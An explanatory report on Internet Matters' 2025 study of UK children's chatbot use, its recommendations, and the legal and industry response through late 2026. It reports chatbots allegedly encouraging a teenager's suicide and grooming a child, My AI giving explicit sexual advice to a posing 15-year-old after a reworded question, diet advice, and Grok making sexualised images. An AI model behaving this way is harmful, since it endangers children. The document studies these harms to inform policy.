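# Internet Matters' "Me, Myself and AI" recommendations on children and AI chatbots, and the response to them

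## What the report found, what it asked for and how it was received

Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* is a report on how children in the United Kingdom use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Internet Matters is a British online safety charity that writes guides for parents and regularly surveys families about children's lives online. It released the report on 13 July 2025, with recommendations to chatbot companies, government, schools, parents and researchers.

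The children's safety duties of the Online Safety Act also took effect in July 2025. The Act, a 2023 UK law enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, requires certain online services to assess and reduce risks to their users. It was unclear how far it covered chatbots. In 2024 a Florida mother sued character.ai, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, alleging that one of the chatbots had held abusive and sexual conversations with her teenage son and encouraged his suicide. In June 2025 a British MP told Parliament that a chatbot on the same service had allegedly groomed a constituent's 12-year-old son.

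The report does not identify who funds the charity or who funded the research. The omission is awkward because the survey ranks products from OpenAI, Google, Snap and Microsoft by popularity, and the recommendations would put new demands on all four companies. Readers therefore have good reason to ask whether any of them supports the charity.

### The research

Most of the report's figures come from a survey Internet Matters carried out in April and May 2025 with 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17. In June, its researchers held four one-hour focus groups with 27 children aged 13 to 17 who regularly used chatbots, and interviewed four experts from the AI sector to inform the recommendations.

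The researchers also tested the products themselves, and some of the replies they got were plainly unsuitable for a child. For 17 days they posed as two invented children on ChatGPT, character.ai and My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. "Elizabeth" was 15, and "Ben" was 12 but gave his age as 14 because the services set a minimum age of 13. Each had a wiped second-hand phone and a new email account. The questions covered homework, bullying, dieting, sex and contact from strangers, and drew on the charity's earlier research with children, the school curriculum in England and a child counsellor's advice.

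Internet Matters acknowledges that this testing was limited, because two profiles cannot represent all children, adults do not type as children do, and 17 days is too short to see how a chatbot's behaviour changes as it accumulates information about a user. It calls its survey representative but does not explain how it recruited the children or weighted their answers. Nobody under 13 took part in the focus groups, although 58% of the 9 to 12-year-olds in the survey had used a chatbot. The groups also included nobody who had tried chatbots and given them up, so the report's many quotations from children come from teenagers who had kept using them.

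### What the children reported

In the survey, 64% of children had used a chatbot. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 43% of all children, followed by Google's Gemini (32%) and My AI (31%). ChatGPT's share had nearly doubled from 23% in 18 months. Chatbot use rose with age, from 53% of those aged 9 to 11 to 67% of those aged 15 to 17.

The report's most quoted percentages cover only the children who had used a chatbot, about 640 of the 1,000 surveyed. Among them, 23% had used one to seek advice, 35% agreed that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend, and 12% agreed that they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. As shares of all the children surveyed, these are roughly 15%, 22% and 8%, though the last figure is still troubling.

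The figures also depend on how the charity asked its questions. When it asked users why they had wanted to chat with a chatbot, 42% chose help with schoolwork, 40% finding something out and 40% curiosity. Only 6% chose "I wanted a friend", and 3% emotional help or therapy. The 35% comes from asking children how far they agreed with a statement. People tend to agree with survey statements, and a child can find a chatbot as easy to talk to as a friend without having gone to it for friendship. The 6% is therefore the better guide to how many children turn to chatbots for friendship, while the 35% is better evidence of how the conversations feel, which is what matters if the worry is misplaced trust. The survey also has more direct evidence on trust, as 40% of users had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice and another 36% were unsure whether they should have any.

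The chart that compares vulnerable children with others on the friendship statements probably has the wrong numbers of chatbot users in its note. The note gives 188 vulnerable children and 802 others, which is nearly the whole sample, while the note to another chart gives 133 and 499. Only the smaller numbers fit the finding that 64% of children use chatbots. The chart's percentages can't be used to tell which numbers are right, because the 50% of vulnerable children and 31% of others who agreed that a chatbot is like a friend average out to 35% with either set.

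### How firm the findings on vulnerable children are

Internet Matters' strongest warnings were about vulnerable children. It counted children as vulnerable if they had an Education, Health and Care Plan (a legal document in England that sets out the support a child with special needs must get), received special educational needs support, or had a physical or mental health condition requiring professional help. This broad group could include both a child who gets help with dyslexia and a child in treatment for depression, and there is no reason to expect them to use chatbots in the same way.

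Of the 188 vulnerable children in the sample, 71% had used a chatbot, against 62% of the other 812. That is a gap of 9 percentage points. But a different 188 children would have given a somewhat different answer, and a little arithmetic shows how different. If both groups were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 188 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 812) ≈ 0.073

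or about 7 points. The true gap could then plausibly lie anywhere between 2 points and 16. Zero is outside that range, so vulnerable children probably do use chatbots more than others, but the survey cannot tell a slight difference from a large one. Even the "probably" depends on the assumption of simple random sampling, which few commercial surveys satisfy. If the way the charity selected and weighted its sample raised the variance by half, the margin would grow to about 9 points, as wide as the gap itself.

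The evidence is firmer on companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or character. Among vulnerable children, 17% had used character.ai, compared with 6% of other children, a gap of 11 points with a margin of error of about 6 points. Vulnerable users were also four times as likely to say they had wanted a friend, at 16% (about 21 of 133) compared with 4% (about 20 of 499). Because so few children gave this answer, the true ratio might be as low as two or as high as seven.

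Because each child was surveyed only once, these findings cannot establish cause and effect. Lonely children may seek out chatbots, time with chatbots may replace time with friends, or something else, such as poor health, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. Internet Matters accepts that the long-term effects of chatbots on children are unknown.

### Ofcom's later figures

More recent numbers suggest that chatbot use has spread further. The regulator Ofcom published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) on 24 November 2026. Children of the Digital Age, an online safety education group, reports in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, and that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper,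 a trade news service, gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17 in *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. A Bengali-language news report by bdnews24.com (2026) also gives the wider age range, which fits Ofcom's headline better.

Internet Matters' 64% and Ofcom's 81% are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not measure growth. Internet Matters counted children who had ever used a chatbot, while Ofcom counted only use in the past six months and included eight-year-olds, both of which should lower its figure. But Ofcom's percentage leaves out children who are not online, which should raise it. Internet Matters may also have missed some users, because its chart covers nine named products and omits Meta's assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram. On balance, use has very likely risen a good deal since spring 2025, though nobody has measured the rise by asking the same question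 twice.

Another Ofcom report shows how much the wording matters. According to the technology news site DIGIT, only 56% of children aged 8 to 17 said they use AI, 25 points below Ofcom's chatbot figure for the same ages. Many did not seem to distinguish between AI tools, and a child who chats to My AI every day may not think of it as "using AI".

The surveys' figures are closer together on companionship, with roughly one user in ten going to a chatbot for company across different questions and samples. Children of the Digital Age reported that in Ofcom's chatbot survey, 53% of child users turned to chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. In DIGIT, 11% of children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Internet Matters' figures were 6% and 12%. Roleplay is more common. bdnews24.com reported that just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had done it with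 a chatbot.

### The recommendations

Internet Matters grouped its recommendations by the people who would have to act on them.

- Industry should practise safety by design, which means considering safety while a product is still on the drawing board instead of adding safeguards after harm. Companies should re-examine products already on the market and, where necessary, pause development until they have assessed the risks. They should match content and features to a child's age, direct children who raise sensitive subjects to trusted sources of help, explain in plain terms how the chatbot works and what it does with their data, and give parents content filters, activity summaries and time limits.
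- Government and regulators should require strong age assurance, meaning methods of establishing or estimating a user's age, from chatbots that are not built for children. Government should clarify how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots, and consider new legislation on AI. The charity also wanted firmer guidance on, and enforcement of, the Children's code, the Information Commissioner's standards for how online services treat children's data.
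- Government and schools should teach media literacy, including AI literacy, at every key stage. The Department for Education should issue guidance on pupils' use of AI, train teachers, supply teaching materials and help schools identify AI tools that are safe for the classroom.
- Parents should watch for services where users create their own chatbots, check the age ratings in app stores and try chatbots out alongside their children. Government should make sure that parents have the information they need.
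- Researchers, with policymakers and industry, should study the long-term effects of chatbots on children, vulnerable children above all, and involve children in decisions about AI.

The report has no separate list of recommendations for Ofcom, and its recommendations chapter mentions the regulator only in a footnote, as the source of a definition of safety by design. Ofcom writes the codes that set out how services can meet their duties under the Act, so some of what the charity asked of "Government" would in practice fall to Ofcom. The charity did not specify which parts, which makes the regulator's response harder to judge.

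Internet Matters bases its case for acting now, before the long-term effects are known, on a comparison with social media. It argues that companies built those platforms without children in mind and added safeguards only after harm had occurred, leaving families as the first line of defence for years. Some of the recommendations depend on this comparison more than others. Readable terms of service, links to a helpline and a clear answer about what the law covers would be worth having even if chatbots turned out to be mostly harmless. Compulsory age checks and a pause in development are more burdensome, and the survey alone is weak support for them because it measured what children do with chatbots and how they feel about them, but not whether they come to harm.

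### Press coverage and official response

Much of the coverage led with friendship. The technology site The Decoder claimed in its headline that vulnerable children were almost three times as likely as others to turn to companion chatbots for friendship. That combines two separate results, the near-threefold difference in using companion chatbots and the fourfold difference in wanting a friend. The article's summary also applied the near-doubling in 18 months to chatbots in general, though Internet Matters had found it for ChatGPT. Neowin, another technology site, also chose an emotional angle with *Children are forming emotional bonds with AI chatbots, report says*. Windows Report's *Kids Are Using AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* also mentioned the lack of oversight in its full headline, which is closer to what the charity wanted changed, but the article opened with advice, late-night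 conversations and isolated children.

The recommendations got much less coverage than the findings. The Decoder ended its article with one sentence on Internet Matters' call for coordinated action by industry, government and schools. Late in 2025, the Scottish broadcaster STV cited the charity's usage figure but not its recommendations in *'We're not keeping up'*, an STV News piece about students who find chatbots addictive and a safety specialist who fears grooming.

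The charity was partly responsible for this. Internet Matters put friendship near the top of its launch release, in which its co-chief executive Rachel Huggins said chatbots were "starting to reshape children's views of 'friendship'". Homework was the most common reason children gave for using chatbots, but it is less newsworthy. The release included the recommendations in full, but placed them after many findings.

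The release included one outside comment, from Derek Ray-Hill, then interim head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. He called for "urgent action from Government and tech companies" to build in safety before chatbots reach the public. Internet Matters presumably invited the comment, so it is better evidence of support from an ally than of an independent assessment. Neither the release nor the STV piece quotes a response to the report from a minister, a government department, Ofcom or a chatbot company, though any of them may have replied elsewhere.

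The government took up the same subject in March 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Growing up in the online world*, a consultation that ran until 26 May. DSIT asked the public about AI chatbots, addictive design features and support for parents, all of which overlap with the charity's concerns. The overlap does not establish that officials relied on the charity's work, because litigants, MPs and other campaigners had by then raised many of the same concerns.

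## Bringing AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act

Internet Matters wanted government to "clarify the regulatory status of AI chatbots under the Act" and make sure suitable safety standards, oversight and enforcement applied to them. It asked government only to consider new AI legislation. The charity was particularly unsure about the Protection of Children Codes, in which Ofcom sets out how services can meet the children's safety duties. The codes might already require some of what it wanted from companies, such as terms of service a child can follow, but only from companies the Act covers.

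### Three routes into the Act

The Online Safety Act regulates types of service, and "chatbot" is not one of the types. The Act covers a chatbot only if it meets the definition of a regulated service or is part of one. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a short explainer for the public, lists three kinds:

- user-to-user services, on which people can encounter content that other users create or share, as on social media
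- search services, which let people search more than one website or database
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot.

User-to-user and search services must protect everyone from criminal content. If children are likely to use them, they must also protect children from some legal material, such as content that promotes eating disorders or encourages serious violence. The duties on criminal content have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). A service that publishes pornography must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from it. This requirement concerns images, video and audio, so it does not obviously cover a chatbot that only writes sexual roleplay.

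The Act places no duties on the provider of a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography, even if many children use it.

### The three products Internet Matters tested

Of the three chatbots the charity's researchers tried, character.ai is the easiest to classify under the Act. Its users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to. A character that one user creates and another talks to is user-generated content, and Ofcom considers whatever the character then writes to be user-generated content too. The law firm Winston Taylor explains this reading in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) and contrasts character.ai with Replika, a companion app whose users each talk only to their own chatbot. On the firm's analysis, Replika is not a user-to-user service, although a child might find the two apps very similar.

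The Act is harder to apply to Snapchat's My AI. Snapchat is a user-to-user service, and Ofcom says in its explainer that the rules cover a chatbot that is part of one. But such a service only has to act against user-generated content, and Winston Taylor points out that replies from a company's own chatbot are not user-generated. Snap might therefore have to consider My AI in its risk assessment but have no duty to act on a particular reply. If a child forwards that reply to a friend, it becomes content shared by a user and the duties apply.

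ChatGPT used as a standalone tool is not covered as a user-to-user service unless it lets people share its output, or chatbots they have made, with other users. Its web search may bring it under the Act as a search service. Ofcom considers a generative AI tool that gives people live results from the internet to be a search service, and Winston Taylor thinks ChatGPT's search function could well qualify. The firm also considers it unsettled whether such a tool controls the underlying search engine or is only a customer of someone else's. The boundary between the search service and the rest of the chatbot is unsettled too, so it is unclear whether the search duties apply when ChatGPT answers a question about dieting from its training alone.

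The Act's coverage was clearest for character.ai, the product that the fewest children used. Only 8% of the children in the Internet Matters survey had used it. The charity was right that how the Act applied to chatbots needed clarifying.

### What Ofcom said, before and after

Ofcom had already tried to explain the position in November 2024, when it published an open letter to online services. The letter was prompted by the death of the Florida teenager and by users who had made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Most of the interpretation set out above comes from that letter. In April 2025 an Ofcom spokesperson told Parliament that chatbots and character services were "caught by the Act in some circumstances but not necessarily all". This is consistent with the letter, although Internet Matters presented it as a qualification. Ofcom had explained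 the law fairly clearly, but the law had a gap in it.

That month, Ofcom also declined requests from some organisations to include measures on generative AI in the first Protection of Children Codes. It said it needed more evidence about the risks and how to manage them, and named generative AI as one of five priorities for later versions. Clarifying the Act's scope would therefore not have produced measures written for chatbots. Even for a company certainly within the Act, as character.ai appears to be, the Codes contained only general measures, designed largely for feeds, posts and messages between people.

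Ofcom published the public explainer on 18 December 2025, five months after the charity's report. It is the plainest official statement of which chatbots fall outside the Act, so it partly met Internet Matters' request, although it came from the regulator rather than government. Ofcom named no products, so parents could not tell from the explainer whether My AI's replies were covered. Ofcom wrote that any change to its powers to close the gap was a matter for government and Parliament, and that it was supporting ministers as they considered one. By then Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools, as the law firm CMS reported in *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025).

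### Grok and the government's response

A public outcry in early 2026 moved the government to legislate. People were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office announced investigations into X, but Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company that provides Grok, according to the law firm JMW in *Non-consensual intimate images*. The Act covered pictures that people posted on X because they were user-generated content. It generally did not cover pictures that a chatbot made without searching the internet, unless they amounted to pornography, as another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, explains in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026).

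On 16 February 2026 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would close the loophole and "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". The press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), mentions Grok repeatedly but does not mention Internet Matters. It also quotes Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, as saying that much of the package mirrored what the NSPCC had been pressing for. The announcement matches part of what Internet Matters recommended, but the government gave Grok as the cause, and other charities could claim to have asked first. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called the package a "welcome downpayment" and wanted a new Online Safety Act.

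The government acted on its promise through amendment 429B to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The amendment gave the secretary of state the power to impose duties on chatbots through regulations, but imposed none itself.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, thought this inadequate and led a set of rival amendments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, one of them would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced material promoting terrorist offences, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatened public safety. It would also have made it a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing it for those risks, or to release one without taking steps to manage any risks found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.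 Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that found eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States. She also told peers that 45 expert organisations supported the amendments.

The offences of failing to assess or manage risk resembled duties that companies in other industries already have. The first offence was much more severe because, as drafted, it did not require the developer to have intended or even foreseen the output. No developer of a large language model can guarantee that it will never write something that encourages dangerous activity. The minister replying for the government asked peers for "breathing space" to get the rules right through consultation, and reminded them that they could reject any resulting regulations.

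The Lords passed Kidron's amendments on 18 March, but the new offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot very probably did not survive into the Act, which became law on 29 April. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, goes through the Act's new offences, including those aimed at tools for making child abuse images and fake nudes, and lists none for supplying an unsafe chatbot. It concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots. Two other firms, Stephenson Harwood and Winston Taylor, describe a power to make rules for chatbots but mention no such offence. A fourth, Wiggin, says the Act created an offence of making available a chatbot that produces certain content. Wiggin's wording closely follows Kidron's amendment, so the firm may have been describing the bill as the Lords left it.

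### What the two new powers allow

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act, creating the power that began as amendment 429B. Ministers may use it to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from AI-generated illegal content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes that the Act singles out, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. An AI service is any internet service with a part that can use AI to generate content, so all three products Internet Matters tested would qualify.

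Regulations could give the providers of those services the same illegal content duties as social networks and search engines, require them to report child sexual abuse material, and let Ofcom investigate and fine them. The regulations could also exempt whole kinds of service. For this purpose, illegal content does not have to be made by users. The Act's usual requirement that it must be makes it unclear whether My AI's replies are covered.

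But the content has to be illegal. A chatbot that coaches a 13-year-old through an extreme diet, or tells a lonely child that nobody else understands them, may do real damage without anyone breaking the law. The children's safety duties exist to deal with legal material of that kind, but they are not among the duties that section 216A allows ministers to extend. Ministers could redefine user-to-user services to include chatbots, but only for the purpose of tackling illegal content or priority offences. Most of what worried Internet Matters, including poor advice, emotional reliance and content unsuitable for a child's age, therefore falls outside section 216A.

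It is also unclear whether some of the most dangerous chatbot output is illegal. Stephenson Harwood gives encouragement of suicide as an example of output that is dangerous but legal, although a person who intentionally encourages suicide commits a crime in England and Wales. Most crimes have a mental element, such as intention, and Winston Taylor notes that the Online Safety Act does not settle whether a chatbot can have one or whether the intention of its provider or user would count instead. If nobody intended the encouragement, it may not be illegal content. Section 216A expressly allows ministers to amend the Act's provisions on bots, so regulations could deal with this. If they do not, the new duties might not cover the kind of case that first drew attention to character.ai.

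The second power covers more kinds of harm than the first, but ministers can use it only to limit children's access. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. It lets ministers require providers to prevent or restrict children's access to particular internet services or features to protect children from a risk of harm, even if the harm involves nothing illegal. Regulations can set different ages for different restrictions, cap the time a child spends on a service, or close it to them at certain hours. Ofcom can enforce these regulations.

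This is essentially a power over access. Ministers could use it to keep under-16s off companion chatbots or to switch off a feature for younger users. It is less suited to improving the answers children get from chatbots they are allowed to use, or to making those chatbots direct them to a helpline. The children's safety duties come closer to doing that, but neither power explicitly extends those duties to chatbots.

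### What had changed by December 2026

Ministers do not appear to have laid any regulations under section 216A by early December 2026. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December unless they lay draft regulations first. Kidron had complained in March that the government's amendment had no time limit. The final Act has this deadline, but ministers could meet it with a report explaining why they need longer. In June, Kanishka Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, said in a written answer, *Internet: Children* (2026), that the government was using the power "to bring unregulated AI chatbots into scope", but those chatbots were still out of scope in early December.

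The access power has a firmer timetable. Ministers published a progress statement on 15 June 2026 and must lay the first regulations within 12 months of it. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and then have another six months, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. DSIT said in July that it intended to lay the first set by the end of 2026, but that set covers a ban on under-16s using social media. Its chatbot rules, which include keeping under-18s off sexualised chatbots, are to follow within a year of the July announcement.

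Ofcom's codes have not caught up with chatbots either. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament one new code and amendments to four existing ones. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, described them in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom recommends that services detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, match uploads against databases of known abuse and terrorist material, and ban users who share child abuse content. It also recommends that services that shield only children from contact by strangers use highly effective age assurance to identify children's accounts. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later.

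Murray's statement does not mention chatbots. Some of the measures could still affect them indirectly, because an abuse image made with AI and uploaded to a social network is regulated like any other. But the grooming measure is about strangers who contact children, and it does not seem to cover cases like that of the 12-year-old on character.ai, where the alleged groomer was the chatbot itself. Nineteen months after Ofcom named generative AI as a priority for its codes, its most visible work on companion chatbots was *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a non-binding discussion paper published eight days after the code changes.

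### Too narrow or too prescriptive

Kidron objected that the government's power ignored legal harms to children and that nobody could tell how ministers would use it. She told the Lords that officials meant to settle on a narrower definition of an AI service later, and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She also disliked giving one secretary of state such freedom to rewrite an Act that Parliament had spent years debating. 5Rights Foundation has likewise welcomed the illegal content duties while calling for rules that address harms to children more broadly, but Kidron founded it, so its view is not independent of hers. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, which advises commercial clients rather than campaigning, identified the same gap and called it "a serious risk of harm, particularly for children".

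The government says the two powers work together. In his June reply, Narayan presented the Crime and Policing Act as the way to deal with illegal content and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act as the way to protect children further. This fairly answers the charge that ministers have ignored legal harms, but it does not explain why chatbots should not have to meet the same children's safety duties as social networks. On the request for new legislation, DSIT had said in its consultation that the Online Safety Act would remain the foundation and that new measures would align with it. The package did not include the separate AI bill that Labour had planned and then postponed in 2025.

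Other critics think the Act already requires too much. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons has criticised it as too prescriptive, and Woodhouse records complaints that it threatens free expression, privacy and data security. This objection is compatible with Kidron's, because a law can miss some services and still regulate others in too much detail. But it is a reason not to close the gap by simply extending every existing duty to chatbots, since Parliament wrote many of those duties with social media in mind.

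Two of the people who shaped the Act disagree that its design is the problem. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that he had chosen a general duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts because any list would go out of date almost immediately. He thought the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped persuade him, had noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. If she is right, a looser Act might suit companies better but would do little for children who use chatbots, because Ofcom would probably wait for Parliament to mention chatbots before acting.

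## Age checks and age-appropriate design by chatbot companies

Internet Matters asked companies to fit their chatbots to a child's age, and asked government to make them check that age. The second request supports the first, because a company cannot give a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old different answers, as the charity wants, if both have typed in the same false date of birth.

"Me, Myself and AI" recommends filters that loosen as a child gets older, and suggests that companies might withhold some features, such as uploading images, from younger children. Links to help would point to services in the child's own country, and pop-ups would explain where an answer came from and how to check it. Parents might get an alert when their child asks about something worrying. The request for age assurance covers only chatbots not built specifically for children, which include most of the popular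 ones.

### What the charity's tests found

When Internet Matters tested ChatGPT, My AI and character.ai in 2025, none checked the age users entered at sign-up. A 14-year-old boy in one of its focus groups had replaced his character.ai account with one that used a false age, probably his mother's, to access chatbots and features unavailable to children.

Safeguards after sign-up were inconsistent. Posing as a 15-year-old girl, the researchers asked My AI for advice about being intimate with a boyfriend for the first time. It gave an explicit answer once, but another time it refused the same question, then partly answered when they reworded it. ChatGPT would not go into detail until the researchers wrote that the girl had just turned 16. Sixteen is the age of consent in the UK, so a fuller answer at that age may be defensible, but ChatGPT accepted the stated age without checking it.

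When the researchers asked about dieting, a character.ai chatbot began to advise on rapid weight loss before a filter cut off the reply, and My AI declined to give specifics but did not say where to get help. ChatGPT linked to Childline, the children's helpline, when they asked where to turn about restrictive eating. At least one company could therefore already do some of the signposting the charity wanted from all of them.

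Parents had little control over how their children used these chatbots. ChatGPT had no parental controls. Character.ai could email parents how long their child had spent on the service and which characters the child had talked to, but parents could not block a character or limit a conversation. Snapchat let parents switch off My AI, but they could not read the conversations or filter topics.

Tests with two invented profiles can show that a failure can happen, but not how often or which product is safest. Chatbots vary their replies to the same question, so a harmless reply is little evidence of safety. If a chatbot gave a harmful answer one time in ten, a tester who asked twice would miss it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and would need to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. My AI's explicit answer is therefore good evidence that its filter was unreliable in mid-2025, while ChatGPT's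 better performance on dieting is much weaker evidence that it was safe.

### How age checks work

Companies have four broad ways to establish a user's age.

- With self-declaration, the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. It costs almost nothing and stops only children who tell the truth.
- Age estimation uses software to judge age from a physical or digital trace, most often a live image of the face. The result can be wrong by a few years, so it works best when the user is well above or below the age limit.
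- Inference from behaviour uses what a company already knows about an account, such as how old it is and how its owner uses it, to predict whether that person is a child. The user does nothing unless the prediction is wrong.
- Identity checks rely on a record that somebody else has verified. The user may match a passport to a live photograph, let a bank confirm their age, or use a digital ID service that checks them once and then vouches for them elsewhere.

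Ofcom requires some regulated services to use "highly effective" age assurance, and it judges a method by four criteria. The method must be technically accurate, getting ages right under test conditions. It must be robust, working in real conditions and against simple tricks. It must be reliable, giving consistent results from trustworthy evidence. And it must be fair, without much larger errors for some groups than for others. Some current checks look weakest on robustness. One mother told Internet Matters that her 12-year-old son had drawn on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil and passed as 15.

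Some age checks that meet Ofcom's standard at 18 do not meet it at 16. Ofcom's guidance lists seven methods that could be highly effective, including credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based estimation, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In October 2026, Ofcom assessed which methods can tell whether someone is 16, a harder problem, in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). It accepted only photo ID matching, bank checks, digital ID and facial age estimation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban*. The other three can show only that a user is 18 or over. Ofcom also rejected self-declaration and parental consent. The assessment was for the government's ban on under-16s using social media, but most of the planned chatbot rules apply at 18, where companies would have more methods to choose from.

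None of the methods is well suited to graduated filtering. A face scan that can be wrong by a few years cannot reliably separate a 10-year-old from a 13-year-old, and young children have no driving licence and often no bank account. Companies can use age assurance to identify which users are probably children, but the graduated filtering Internet Matters wants would have to rely largely on what parents tell them.

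Companies have adopted age checks quickly since the children's safety duties took effect. *Online Safety*, by the law firm RPC, reports that Ofcom counted 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom did not assess whether the checks kept out children below a minimum age. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom warned in the same review about social media companies that ask users their age and then rely on inference to catch false answers. OpenAI has since chosen a similar approach for ChatGPT.

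Accuracy also means different things for different methods. Research published by the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, separates methods that estimate an age from methods that return a yes or no. The natural measure is the average error in years for the first kind and how often the answer is wrong for the second. A yes-or-no check can mistake children for adults or adults for children, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. For a hypothetical chatbot with 1,000 users, 200 of them children, a check that misses 10% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children would misclassify 20 children and 40 adults.

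Children let through: 200 × 0.10 = 20

Adults restricted: 800 × 0.05 = 40

The company would restrict 220 people, 18% of them adults. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were children, the same check would restrict about 48 adults and 45 children, so most of the restrictions would be mistakes. These error rates also apply only if nobody cheats. If a tenth of the 180 children caught in the first case borrowed an adult's login, another 18 would get through, nearly doubling the number missed.

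### The Children's code

The Children's code, which covers most online services that children are likely to use, applies to chatbots whether or not the Online Safety Act does. Under the code, companies can either establish users' ages with a certainty that matches the risks or apply its protections to everyone. A chatbot company that does not want to check ages could therefore treat every user's data as it would a child's.

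Internet Matters said it was unclear whether chatbot companies were complying with the code. In the best-known case against one of them, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found in October 2023 that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks My AI posed to children, and threatened to stop the company from processing their data. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a fuller risk assessment. The intervention had some value, but about a year later the charity's researchers got an explicit answer from My AI. The code mainly covers data, so a chatbot could follow it closely and still give a child terrible advice.

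### What companies changed

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta have all made substantial changes since July 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, but they cannot read the conversations. In January 2026, the company began using stated age, account age and patterns of use to predict which users are under 18. It gives those users a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can verify their age with a selfie or ID.

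In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It said it would combine its own model for estimating users' ages with third-party age checks. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version with parental controls, but left its general AI assistant available to them.

These changes meet some of the charity's requests better than others. OpenAI's controls come closest to the parental controls the charity described, though a parent has to set them up. OpenAI applies one set of restrictions to all teenagers, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get much the same ChatGPT, which falls well short of graduated filtering. Character.AI and Meta did something like the pause in development the charity wanted, but only after children had been using the products for a long time. None of these changes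 gives children the plain explanations of how a chatbot works and what happens to their data. Snapchat's main parental control, the switch that turns off My AI, predates the report.

There is no good reason to credit Internet Matters with any of these changes. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and a week later the company promised parental controls. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its changes. Companies can also reverse voluntary changes. For much the same reason, *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies, with Character.AI as its main example.

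### The July 2026 measures

On 15 June 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, announced that chatbots would not be allowed to offer sexually explicit content to under-18s. In its July response to the consultation, her department, DSIT, said that under-18s would be barred from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and that other chatbots would have to block under-18s from sexually explicit and sexual role-play features.

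The July response added mandatory breaks for all users under 18. DSIT has not decided how long or frequent these should be and will take advice from an expert panel. It also promised to act on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice and said it would consider every option, including banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards were not enough. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt.

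DSIT has promised the chatbot regulations by July 2027 but has not said when they would take effect, and the work on mental health advice has no deadline for a decision. A child who was 15 when Internet Matters published its report could well be 17 before any of these rules protects them.

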